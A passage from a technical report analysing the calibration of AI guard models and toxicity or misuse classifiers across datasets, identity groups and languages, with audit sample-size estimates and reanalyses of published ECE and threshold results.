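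$$T = \max_{g,\,\gamma}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,g(X_i)>\gamma} (Y_i - S_i - \delta)\,g(X_i)$$

The sum includes only examples with a predicted error above a cut-off γ, and the maximum is over all cut-offs and all models. If some group's scores are too low by more than δ, and a model can recognise that group, the labels will exceed the scores by more than δ and T will be large. To find out how large T can get by chance, the auditor draws artificial labels with probability S + δ and recalculates T, repeating this many times. Each repetition searches all the models and cut-offs, so the comparison accounts for the number of attempts. Adding more models only slightly increases the evidence needed to detect a subgroup.

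Feng and colleagues applied this test to a toxic-comment classifier, using 2,000 to 6,000 labelled comments and a tolerance of 0.05. The test showed that the classifier's scores were too low for some comments, and a plot of the running sum suggested that the problem was widespread. In a second test, on a model that predicts hospital readmissions, the predicted risk was too high for what appeared to be a small subgroup. The test detected miscalibration more often than the alternatives they tried, but in their simulations the miscalibrated group always made up at least 30% of the data, a much larger share than most languages have of a chatbot's traffic. A negative result is weak evidence of calibration, since the sample may be too small or the models may not identify the affected group.

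Auditors may also want to add labels gradually and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, rechecking after every batch raises the risk of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for any failing subgroup above a minimum size and stays valid no matter when the auditor stops. The procedure tests performance, such as accuracy, instead of calibration.

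### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose a classifier gives a score of s to a set of prompts in one subgroup, and their real rate of harm is r. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, an audit needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{s(1-s)}+0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-s}\right)^2$$

| Score and real rate | Prompts needed for one comparison | Prompts needed if it is one of 200 |
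| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 170 | 440 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 195 | 500 |
| 0.3 and 0.35 | 680 | 1,750 |
| 0.02 and 0.04 | 480 | 1,150 |

As a rule of thumb, detecting a 10-point gap between a subgroup's misuse rate and its score takes about 200 labelled prompts from that subgroup, or about 500 if the audit makes 200 comparisons. These prompts must all have roughly the same score, so 200 Swahili prompts spread over the whole range are not enough. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. Comparing two subgroups takes about twice as many prompts from each as comparing one subgroup with its score, because both measured rates contain sampling error.

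The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If one user sent 50 variations of the same request, the auditor learns little more from them than from one, so keeping only one or two is safer.

A full audit of 20 languages and ten bins, with 170 prompts for each combination, would require 34,000 labels, or 88,000 with the correction for 200 comparisons. Rare languages may not have enough prompts to label. If 1% of traffic is in Bengali and 1% of those prompts score close to 0.3, an operator has to collect about 1.7 million prompts to find 170 such prompts. Checking only the scores near the operator's thresholds is usually more practical.

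## What tests show across request types, datasets and identity mentions

No one appears to have published an estimate of grouping loss for a misuse classifier. The closest evidence comes from studies that report calibration error by dataset or by the identity a comment mentions. The error varies a lot between these groups. This variation is grouping loss only if texts with the same score are harmful at different rates in different groups, which most studies don't report directly.

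Unequal ECEs across subgroups don't prove grouping loss. Suppose that, whatever the topic, 10% of prompts scored 0.1 are harmful and 60% of prompts scored 0.9 are harmful. If nearly all cooking questions score 0.1 and nearly all weapons questions score 0.9, the ECE is close to 0 for cooking and close to 0.3 for weapons. Yet the grouping loss between the two topics is zero, because prompts with the same score are equally likely to be harmful in both, and replacing 0.9 with 0.6 would correct the error. Errors in opposite directions at the same score are much better evidence of grouping loss, because no single replacement score could correct both.

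### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested six of their nine guard models on prompts, using seven datasets and 15 confidence bins. On the five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 5.0% to 33.8% and the original Llama Guard's from 9.0% to 29.6%. WildGuard's highest ECE and Llama Guard's lowest were both on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The other two datasets contain only harmful prompts, so ECE on them mostly reflects how many harmful requests each model caught. It was 4.4% for WildGuard on SimpleSafetyTests and 68.1% for Llama Guard on HarmBench. Calibration error tended to be higher on adversarial prompts.

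One of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried gives some evidence of whether the scores were too high or too low, which these ECEs don't show. Contextual calibration measures a guard model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank prompt, then removes that bias from every score. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 9.5 for every prompt. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gives a blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so the correction cuts its odds of "unsafe" by more than half.

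| Dataset | Share of prompts that are harmful | Llama Guard 3: ECE before and after raising all scores | Aegis-Guard-Defensive: ECE before and after lowering all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 14.5% → 21.7% | 20.5% → 9.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 13.9% → 28.3% | 30.2% → 15.6% |
| XSTest | 44% | 13.9% → 8.0% | 23.5% → 16.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 20.5% → 15.0% | 8.0% → 12.4% |
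| Aegis | 65% | 33.4% → 26.3% | 16.4% → 22.0% |

Raising Llama Guard 3's scores helped on three datasets and hurt on two. Lowering Aegis-Guard-Defensive's scores also helped on three and hurt on two. This is consistent with each model's scores being too high on some datasets and too low on others. The results don't prove it, because a correction can also overshoot. For example, scores that were slightly too low on OpenAI's dataset could have become far too high.

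Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% on both OpenAI's dataset and XSTest, but raising its scores doubled the error on one and nearly halved it on the other. Two subgroups with equal ECEs may therefore have errors in opposite directions.

Much of this pattern follows the share of harmful prompts in each dataset. Raising scores hurt results on the two datasets where harmful prompts are rarest, as their low prevalence predicts. The datasets also follow different policies, whereas an operator normally has only one. The differences between datasets therefore suggest that a similar problem could occur within an operator's traffic, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be.

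Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest and used it on every dataset. For Llama Guard, this lowered the ECE on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4% but raised it on OpenAI's dataset from 9.0% to 12.0%. Its average ECE over all seven datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For Aegis-Guard-Permissive, the XSTest temperature nearly doubled the ECE on ToxicChat, from 8.2% to 14.9%. On WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the dataset's own training data worked better than the XSTest temperature, so the best temperature depends on the prompts.

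Liu and colleagues also split a single dataset of responses by the language model that wrote them. This comparison is cleaner because all the responses were labelled under the same scheme. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on 62 responses from Qwen and 37.3% on 59 from Koala. Chance could explain part of this 28-point difference, because the samples are small and these are the lowest and highest of ten groups, but probably not all of it.

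### Newer guard models

Recent guard models still have very different ECEs on different datasets. Lek and colleagues tested several of them in 2026. These are their results on the three datasets that consist of prompts and include both harmful and benign ones:

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 26.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.8% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
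| NemoGuard | 4.9% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 4.0% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.5% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| WildGuard | 8.0% | 20.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 appear in both studies. Their ECEs are lower here on all three datasets, and Llama Guard 3's are only about half of what Liu and colleagues found. Details such as the prompt template and the bins can evidently change ECE a great deal, so comparing ECEs across studies is risky. Still, both studies found the same pattern within each model. WildGuard's ECE was highest on OpenAI's dataset and lowest on XSTest, while Llama Guard 3's was almost the same on all three.

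Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can produce almost no intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. Inputs with very different true probabilities can therefore get the same score.

### Errors that cancel between benchmarks

Hu's Safety-Flag allows a more direct test, because it includes the ECE for all items together and for each benchmark. It has about 1,400 items, 198 to 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Roughly half of the items from each benchmark are harmful, so differences in prevalence can't explain differences in calibration. Hu used six general-purpose language models as moderators and measured ECE on confidence, with ten bins.

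OLMo-2-7B had an overall ECE of 0.127, but its ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails and 0.039 on Aegis. The Aegis figure is as low as can be expected, since even a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.05 on 200 items if its confidence values were evenly spread.

The overall ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the benchmark ECEs. The benchmarks are almost the same size, so a plain average is close enough, and the gap between that average and the overall ECE shows how much of the error cancels when the benchmarks are pooled.

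| Model | ECE for all items together | Average of the seven benchmark ECEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.197 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.370 |

For five models the two figures are nearly equal, so the errors on different benchmarks are mostly in the same direction. These models are overconfident almost everywhere. For OLMo, about a quarter of the average error disappears when the benchmarks are combined. Small-sample bias slightly raises the benchmark ECEs for every model, but for the other five the two figures differ by at most 0.005.

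OLMo's accuracy suggests where its calibration errors cancelled. It was right on about 88% of XSTest items and 82% of WildGuard items, but only half of BeaverTails items. If it was underconfident on XSTest and WildGuard and overconfident on the other five datasets, the errors would average out to 0.11, which is consistent with the overall ECE of 0.127.

### What a "safe" verdict means on each benchmark

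We can infer little about the rate of harm at a given score from an ECE on confidence. But Hu also gives the miss and false alarm rates on each benchmark, and from these we can work out how many of the items a model passed as safe were harmful. This treats the verdict as a score with only two values.

| Benchmark | Harmful share of the items OLMo passed | Harmful share of the items Gemma passed |
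| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 50% | 17% |
| ToxiGen | 42% | 3% |
| Ethics | 42% | 7% |
| ToxiChat | 40% | 12% |
| Aegis | 26% | 8% |
| WildGuard | 25% | 14% |
| XSTest | 15% | 0% |
| All benchmarks | 37% | 9% |

Overall, an item that OLMo passes has a 37% chance of being harmful. That figure is 22 points too high for XSTest and 13 points too low for BeaverTails. With flagged items included and sampling error corrected, the grouping loss explained by the benchmarks is about 0.013 for OLMo's verdicts and 0.002 for Gemma's. This means that a benchmark's rate of harm typically differs from the overall rate for the same verdict by about 11 percentage points for OLMo and 5 for Gemma.

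This is the grouping loss of the verdict, which is coarser than the score. Some of the difference between benchmarks might disappear if we compared items with exactly the same score. The benchmarks also contain different kinds of text. XSTest and WildGuard consist of prompts, but BeaverTails has prompts with responses, Ethics has descriptions of actions, and ToxiGen has statements about groups of people. A misuse classifier only has to judge prompts, which are more alike than this mix.

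The wording of the task also matters. The models chose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag), and in a separate test Hu swapped the two letters. Before the swap, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items in Ethics and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones. After it, OLMo missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. OLMo's pattern of errors therefore depends on the template as well as the model, and another template could change which benchmarks have scores that are too low.

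### Temperature scaling and human review in Safety-Flag

Hu tested temperature scaling by fitting one temperature per model on half of the items and evaluating it on the other half, over 20 random splits. ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.048 for OLMo, from 0.169 to 0.037 for Gemma, and from 0.368 to 0.118 for Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the strongest correction. Hu reports these results only for all benchmarks together.

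We can roughly estimate that OLMo's ECE on BeaverTails would be at least 0.24 after temperature scaling, five times its overall ECE of 0.048. Before scaling, OLMo was right on about 50% of the BeaverTails items, with an ECE of 0.446. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.94. Dividing the logits by OLMo's fitted temperature of 2.7 turns a confidence of 0.94 into about 0.74, and because of the shape of the formula, the new average can be higher than this but not lower. Scaling doesn't change any verdicts, so OLMo's accuracy would still be about 50%, at least 0.24 below its average confidence. On any benchmark where OLMo was already underconfident, scaling would increase the error. Hu has released the confidence scores for every item, so anyone could check this estimate.

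Hu also tested sending the half of the items with the lowest model confidence to human reviewers. This lowered the error rate on the remaining items for every model, from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

A variation on this test gives some of the best evidence that the same confidence from OLMo means different accuracy on different benchmarks. Hu reviewed the least confident half of each benchmark instead of the least confident half of all items. If a given confidence meant the same accuracy everywhere, and higher confidence meant higher accuracy, choosing from all items together would do at least as well. For OLMo, it left an error rate of 24.7%, compared with 19.3% when choosing within each benchmark. This is probably because OLMo was very confident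 in its BeaverTails verdicts, so choosing from all items together left many of them unreviewed, and half were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B showed a smaller difference in the same direction (33.2% and 29.9%). For the other four models, the two methods' error rates were within about one percentage point.

Hu tested four dedicated guards on six benchmarks, and their average ECEs ranged from 0.076 (Aegis) to 0.178 (ShieldGemma). ECE was computed separately for each benchmark before averaging, so errors on different benchmarks can't cancel out, but the averages don't show how much each guard's ECE varied between benchmarks.

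### Comments that mention an identity

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, divided texts by content within a single dataset, which avoids mixing labelling policies. The dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments on news articles, about 8% of them toxic. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments and tested it on 20,000 others. The overall ECE was 0.013, but the ECE for comments mentioning a given identity ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across the eight identities tested. Surana concludes that the classifier is significantly miscalibrated for every identity, despite near-perfect overall calibration.

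The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the groups have only 83 to 566 comments, spread over 15 bins, and sampling error alone would produce high ECEs. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have. The lower value assumes that 60% of scores are close to zero and the rest are evenly spread, and the higher value assumes that all scores are evenly spread.

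| Identity mentioned | Comments | Measured ECE | ECE expected from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Black | 146 | 0.095 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | 0.05–0.08 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Female | 566 | 0.039 | 0.04–0.05 |
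| None | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.006–0.009 |

Most of the measured ECE values are about what chance would produce. The clearest exception is the group of comments that mention white people. If the bins sort comments by confidence instead of toxicity score, the chance values would be about 30% lower, and more groups would stand out. Another check doesn't depend on the bins. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if it were the only cause of the measured ECE, multiplying each group's ECE by that square root would give similar results. The results are between 0.9 and 1.5 for all nine rows, although the largest group has more than 200 times as many comments as the smallest.

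Surana's confidence intervals don't settle whether calibration differs between comments that mention an identity and those that don't. All eight intervals exclude a difference of zero, but they come from bootstrapping, which resamples the same few comments and so adds a second round of sampling error. The intervals also extend much further above the measured difference than below it, which is a typical sign of the resulting bias. For comments that mention Black people, for example, the measured difference is 0.085 and the interval runs from 0.077 to 0.180. Even a perfectly calibrated small group could have an interval that excludes zero.

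The overall ECE is low mainly because only about 9% of the test comments mention an identity. Their average ECE of 0.06 adds only about 0.005 to the weighted average of all groups, which is about 0.014. This is barely more than the overall ECE of 0.013, so errors cancel little between groups here, whereas OLMo's errors partly cancelled between benchmarks.

The classifier's most confident predictions give better evidence of grouping loss. When Surana kept only the 70% of predictions with the highest confidence, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the error rate for comments that mention white people was still 11.4 percentage points higher than for comments that mention no identity. If the same cut-off applied to all comments, very confident predictions were wrong about 12% of the time for comments that mention white people and less than 1% of the time for comments that mention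 no identity. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. For comments that mention Muslims, women or men, the gap had already shrunk to about one point or less when Surana kept 80% of predictions.

Surana blames the remaining errors on harmless comments with high toxicity scores, such as a description of someone's skin colour that scored 0.91. But only 0.5% of the harmless comments that mention white people scored above 0.9. Most of the errors with more than 90% confidence are therefore probably toxic comments that scored below 0.1. If so, very low scores understate the risk for this group, although the best-known complaint about toxicity classifiers is that they overstate it.

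### Training methods meant to treat groups equally

Surana also trained two versions of the classifier with methods designed to help small groups. Reweighting gives more weight to comments whose combination of identity and label is rare. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the classifier currently does worst on.

| Training method | Overall ECE | ECE with no identity mentioned | ECE for comments mentioning white people |
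| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Reweighting | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.257 |
| Group DRO | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.135 |

Reweighting made the classifier better at ranking toxic comments that mention no identity above harmless comments that mention one, but it made calibration much worse. An ECE of 0.257 on 276 comments is far too high to be sampling error. Scores for most harmless comments that mention white people moved closer to zero, but 3.8% of these comments now scored above 0.99, up from none.

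Group DRO made the groups' ECEs almost equal by making them all high. An auditor who looked only at the differences between groups would have preferred it to the standard classifier. Group DRO's overall ECE is uncertain, because 0.134 is higher than is possible given the group figures, and Surana's abstract gives 0.118.

Temperature scaling changed nothing for any of the three classifiers, since the best temperature was always 1.0. Leaving out the least confident predictions worked well for the standard classifier and less well after reweighting. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose. Choosing a separate threshold for each identity barely helped the standard classifier. The extra error rate fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments that mention white people and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments that mention Muslims.

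Identity words may matter much less for misuse classifiers than for toxicity classifiers, because a toxic comment insults or attacks someone, while a harmful prompt asks for help with something dangerous and can be perfectly polite. Other words could play a similar role, though. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. The test can't measure calibration because all of these prompts are harmless, but it shows that some guard models react to individual words. Prompts that contain those words would be a sensible subgroup to audit.

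### How close anyone has come to a direct estimate

The closest available evidence to a direct estimate comes from hate-speech detection. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* applied the estimator from *Beyond Calibration* to six hate-speech detectors on 14 datasets, then used the results to predict how much more further training would improve decisions than recalibration alone. The predictions explained about half of the variation in the actual improvement, while the Brier score and the usual calibration errors explained at most a tenth. Estimates that were mostly noise couldn't have predicted the improvement this well, so some hate-speech detectors have grouping loss that matters in practice. This makes it more likely that misuse classifiers have it too.

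Several studies of safety classifiers report related results but do not measure calibration by type of request. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity. It found them reasonably well calibrated overall, but reported only their accuracy by category of harm. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to score paraphrases alike and found that this also improved their calibration, but did not report results by subgroup. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to Kumar and colleagues' PolyGuard, found that the average F1 of guard models on its Instagram rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Miscalibration is only one possible cause of this gap, as with the F1 gaps between languages.

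The data behind ProbGuard would allow a direct estimate, though for half-written responses and not for prompts. The 16 continuations that Huang and colleagues generated for each one are like 16 labels for the same item. Write q for the unsafe share of an item's continuations. Among items with the same predicted risk S, the values of q vary because the true risks Q differ and because 16 continuations are a small sample. Subtracting the sampling error leaves the grouping loss at that score:

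$$\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S) = \operatorname{Var}(q \mid S) - \frac{E[q(1-q) \mid S]}{15}$$

Huang and colleagues evaluated ProbGuard on responses to 3,000 prompts, 1,000 from each of three datasets. They used the Brier score and ECE to compare its predictions with these estimates. The same predictions and estimates would be enough to calculate the grouping loss, overall and for each dataset.

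## What tests show across languages

When language models answer the same questions in several languages, they tend to be less accurate outside English, and their confidence doesn't fall far enough to match. The calibration errors in those languages are therefore mostly overconfidence, so they don't cancel out when results are pooled across languages. They still barely affect the pooled figure if most traffic is English. The best evidence is about models' confidence in their answers, across many kinds of task. There appears to be no published test of how well a misuse classifier's probability of harm is calibrated in each language.

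### The same questions in 14 languages

Du and colleagues' main experiment used the same 25 language models as their comparison of translations. These are open-weight decision models, which applications use to route requests or block harmful ones. They came from the top of a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. Each model answered 1,880 English multiple-choice questions and 23,746 matching questions in 13 other languages. Because the questions match, differences in topic can't explain differences between languages, but the effects of translation still could.

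For each language L, Du and colleagues compared the change in confidence with the change in accuracy:

$$\text{Gap} = (\text{confidence}_L - \text{confidence}_{\text{English}}) - (\text{accuracy}_L - \text{accuracy}_{\text{English}})$$

If accuracy is 10 points lower in Swahili than in English and confidence is also 10 points lower, the gap is zero. If confidence is only 4 points lower, the gap is +6, which means the model is 6 points more overconfident in Swahili than in English.

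Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. In English, the models' confidence averaged 0.4 points above their accuracy, so an audit in English would have shown little overconfidence on average. Individual models ranged from 6.4 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. The gap was positive in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, so a few bad models can't explain it.

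The last column of this table shows how accurate the models' answers are above a confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Gap | Accuracy above the English threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
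| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 92.4% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | +1.2 | 93.3% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

### Safety questions

On safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. In Swahili, the safety gap was 11.6 points, the largest for any combination of language and category. But the safety category includes both harmful requests and toxic text, and the results differ between the two.

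| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTP-LX | Toxicity | 56.6% | −6.1 | −1.3 | +4.7 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Harmful requests | 90.8% | −4.7 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| MultiJail | Harmful requests | 84.0% | −3.5 | −1.5 | +1.9 |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Harmful requests | 89.6% | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |

The three benchmarks of harmful requests are the closest to a misuse classifier's task, and their average gaps range from 0.1 to 3.1 points. Much of the Swahili result probably comes from RTP-LX, where accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English. Accuracy on safety questions is an average of at most four benchmarks per language, so RTP-LX alone accounts for at least 9 of the 15 points by which it was lower in Swahili. Even in English, the models' answers differed from more than 40% of the RTP-LX labels,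 so 11.6 points is a poor estimate of how overconfident a misuse classifier would be on Swahili requests.

Safety accuracy fell by only 5 points in Tamil, but a language model translated the Tamil toxicity items, which tends to make them easier. People translated the Swahili items, so the smaller drop in Tamil doesn't mean the models handle it better.

Because the gap measures confidence in the chosen answer, it doesn't show whether the probability of harm is too high or too low.

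### An English threshold in other languages

An application might accept a model's answer only when its confidence is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At the same thresholds, 90.0% of the accepted Tamil answers were right, so the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, even though a smaller share of answers cleared the threshold in Tamil (about 80%) than in English (85%).

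This result is close to direct evidence of grouping loss. Answers that clear the threshold are wrong 5% of the time in English and 10% of the time in Tamil, much as OLMo's "safe" verdicts meant different things on different benchmarks. Part of the difference could again disappear among answers with exactly equal confidence, because Tamil answers may more often lie just above the threshold.

Du and colleagues also fitted a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled items, which lowered the average ECE outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, though, and can do little to improve ranking, which was also worse outside English. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 89.5% in English and 85.3% for the same items in Tamil.

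A separate threshold for each language, fitted on 500 items, brought accuracy back to 94.9%. With 200 items it was 94.7%, and with 50 it was 93.7%. This left more work for people, because to reach 95% accuracy in every language, the models could accept only 73% of answers on average and 60% in Tamil.

### Diluted errors and cancelling errors

Suppose 95% of an operator's traffic is English, with confidence 0.4 points too high, and 5% is Swahili, with confidence 3.9 points too high (the English figure plus the Swahili gap of 3.5). The average over all traffic is

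$$0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 3.9 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The pooled figure is almost as good as the English one because Swahili has a weight of only 5%, which dilutes its error even though no errors have cancelled. A pooled ECE has the same weakness.

A single correction can reduce the error in every language when the errors run in the same direction, but not when they run in opposite directions. Du and colleagues' results mostly fit the first case. For the 13 models built on Gemma 4, a temperature fitted only on English lowered the average ECE in the other languages from 4.0% to 3.0%, and temperatures fitted on each language lowered it to 2.4%. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 improved by similar amounts. But for the two built on Qwen3.5, the English temperature raised the ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%.

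Recalibration can turn diluted errors into cancelling ones. In the example, lowering all confidence by 0.6 points would bring the pooled average error to zero. English would then be 0.2 points underconfident and Swahili 3.3 points overconfident, so the two languages would be as far apart as before. If a developer recalibrates on mostly English traffic and then reports a very low ECE, the low figure may reflect the same cancellation.

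Errors can also cancel between tasks within one language. When Du and colleagues pooled all the tasks in each language, the average ECE was 5.2% in English and 4.3% in Swahili, so the models looked better calibrated in Swahili. When they calculated the ECE for each benchmark and then averaged, it was 7.2% in English and 9.5% in Swahili. The order most likely reversed because more errors cancel between tasks in Swahili, although small samples raise the benchmark figures and the two averages weight tasks differently.

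Not every model becomes more overconfident outside English. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of smaller language models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reading, not safety. On the knowledge questions, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

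LLaMA3 may even have been overconfident in some languages and underconfident in others. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23.1% and its ECE was 41.9%. If a model is underconfident throughout, its ECE can't be higher than its accuracy, so LLaMA3 must have been overconfident about at least some of its Chinese answers. Pooling Chinese with a language in which it was underconfident could therefore hide calibration errors in both.

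### Other tests of a single threshold

Two more 2026 studies apply one threshold to many languages, though neither uses safety tasks. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The services had to identify what the user wanted from 59 options, such as setting an alarm. The system acted on an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9.

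OpenAI's gpt-6-luna cleared this threshold for 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. All three services cleared it more often in English than in any of the other 50 languages. In every language, at most 8.2% of their accepted answers were wrong.

For gpt-6-luna, every language's ECE was within 1.8 points of the English figure, but the share of accepted answers differed by up to 32 points. A model that is less accurate in Javanese should also be less confident in it. If it is, it can be well calibrated in both English and Javanese and still send far more Javanese requests to a person.

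Yao and colleagues' main result is that, among requests answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points. This alone doesn't show miscalibration, because looking only at correct answers can produce a difference even for a perfectly calibrated model, as can splitting prompts by their true label.

When Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language to keep errors at about 5%, the services still accepted English requests at a rate 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. Translating every request into English first reduced this gap to between 7 and 14 points.

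Fitting a separate threshold for each language also requires enough labels. In a smaller test with gpt-6-luna, error rates exceeded the 5% target in 17 of 51 languages when each language's threshold was fitted on 83 requests, but in only 12 when the English threshold was used for every language.

Error rates were higher when gpt-6-luna had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Up to 29% of its accepted answers were wrong, with the highest rate in Urdu. Its ECE on this task differed detectably from the English figure in 10 of 14 languages.

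*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) gives a clearer example of cancellation. The researchers trained a small statistical model to sort news articles in 16 languages used in Africa into seven topics. For each article, the system keeps every topic whose probability is above a cut-off. If only one topic remains, the system assigns it to the article. Otherwise, it asks a person. The researchers chose a single cut-off so that the right topic would be among those kept 90% of the time.

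The system kept the right topic for 90.2% of articles across all languages, 77.5% of Somali articles and 96.4% of Nigerian Pidgin articles. Fitting the cut-off to pooled data sets the average, so any language below 90% must be offset by others above it. When the system labelled a Somali article without help, it was right 79.5% of the time.

A separate cut-off for each language brought every language to between 89% and 91%. The share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. Vangala and Vangala found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to set the cut-offs, if the labels came from the same source as the articles to be sorted.

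They also tested a tweet-sentiment model on two languages missing from its training data. With the pooled cut-off, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets without help, and only about a third of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three options. A guard model could have a similar problem whenever users write in a language missing from its training data.

### What developers of multilingual guard models report

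Developers of multilingual guard models also usually report results at a decision threshold rather than calibration. Kumar and colleagues report F1, recall and how well PolyGuard identifies the type of harm, but no calibration figure. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports only F1 for a classifier that was trained on 13 languages and covers 100. The *BabelSafe* benchmark (2026) compares 11 existing guard models by recall, false positive rate and F1.

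Papers sometimes use the word "calibrated" without reporting a calibration test. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for 11 languages as having a "calibrated threshold". The only evidence it gives is that the model's average F1 is almost the same for prompts (0.880) as for responses (0.885).

F1 can also hide scores that are too high in one language. HarmBench contains only harmful examples, so F1 on it depends only on recall. The smaller CREST model has an F1 of 80.9 in English and 91.5 in Javanese on HarmBench, which implies recall of 68% and 84%. On the Aegis test set, which includes safe examples, its F1 falls from 84.2 in English to 80.2 in Javanese. Higher scores for all Javanese text, harmful or not, would produce this pattern, but Bansal and Mishra don't report the false positive rates that could confirm it.

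Separate rates for misses and false alarms are more informative. The smaller model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) wrongly flags about two thirds of the safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, while missing fewer harmful prompts than in English. If half of the prompts in those languages were harmful, less than 60% of the flagged ones would be harmful. A likely explanation is that the model's scores are too high in these languages.

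*SingGuard* (2026) reports the opposite problem in several other guard models, which too rarely flag harmful prompts in languages other than English. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, MD-Judge caught 68% of the toxic texts in an English dataset, 6% in a Ukrainian one and less than 1% in a collection of Thai tweets. The datasets contain different texts, so language may not explain the whole difference. Still, an operator can't assume that a guard's scores err in the same direction in every language, or that two guards err in the same direction in one language.

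*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) breaks down its results by language to see whether aggregate scores "hide uneven coverage". Developers with access to the models' scores could also use the same labelled prompts to publish calibration by language.

### Possible causes

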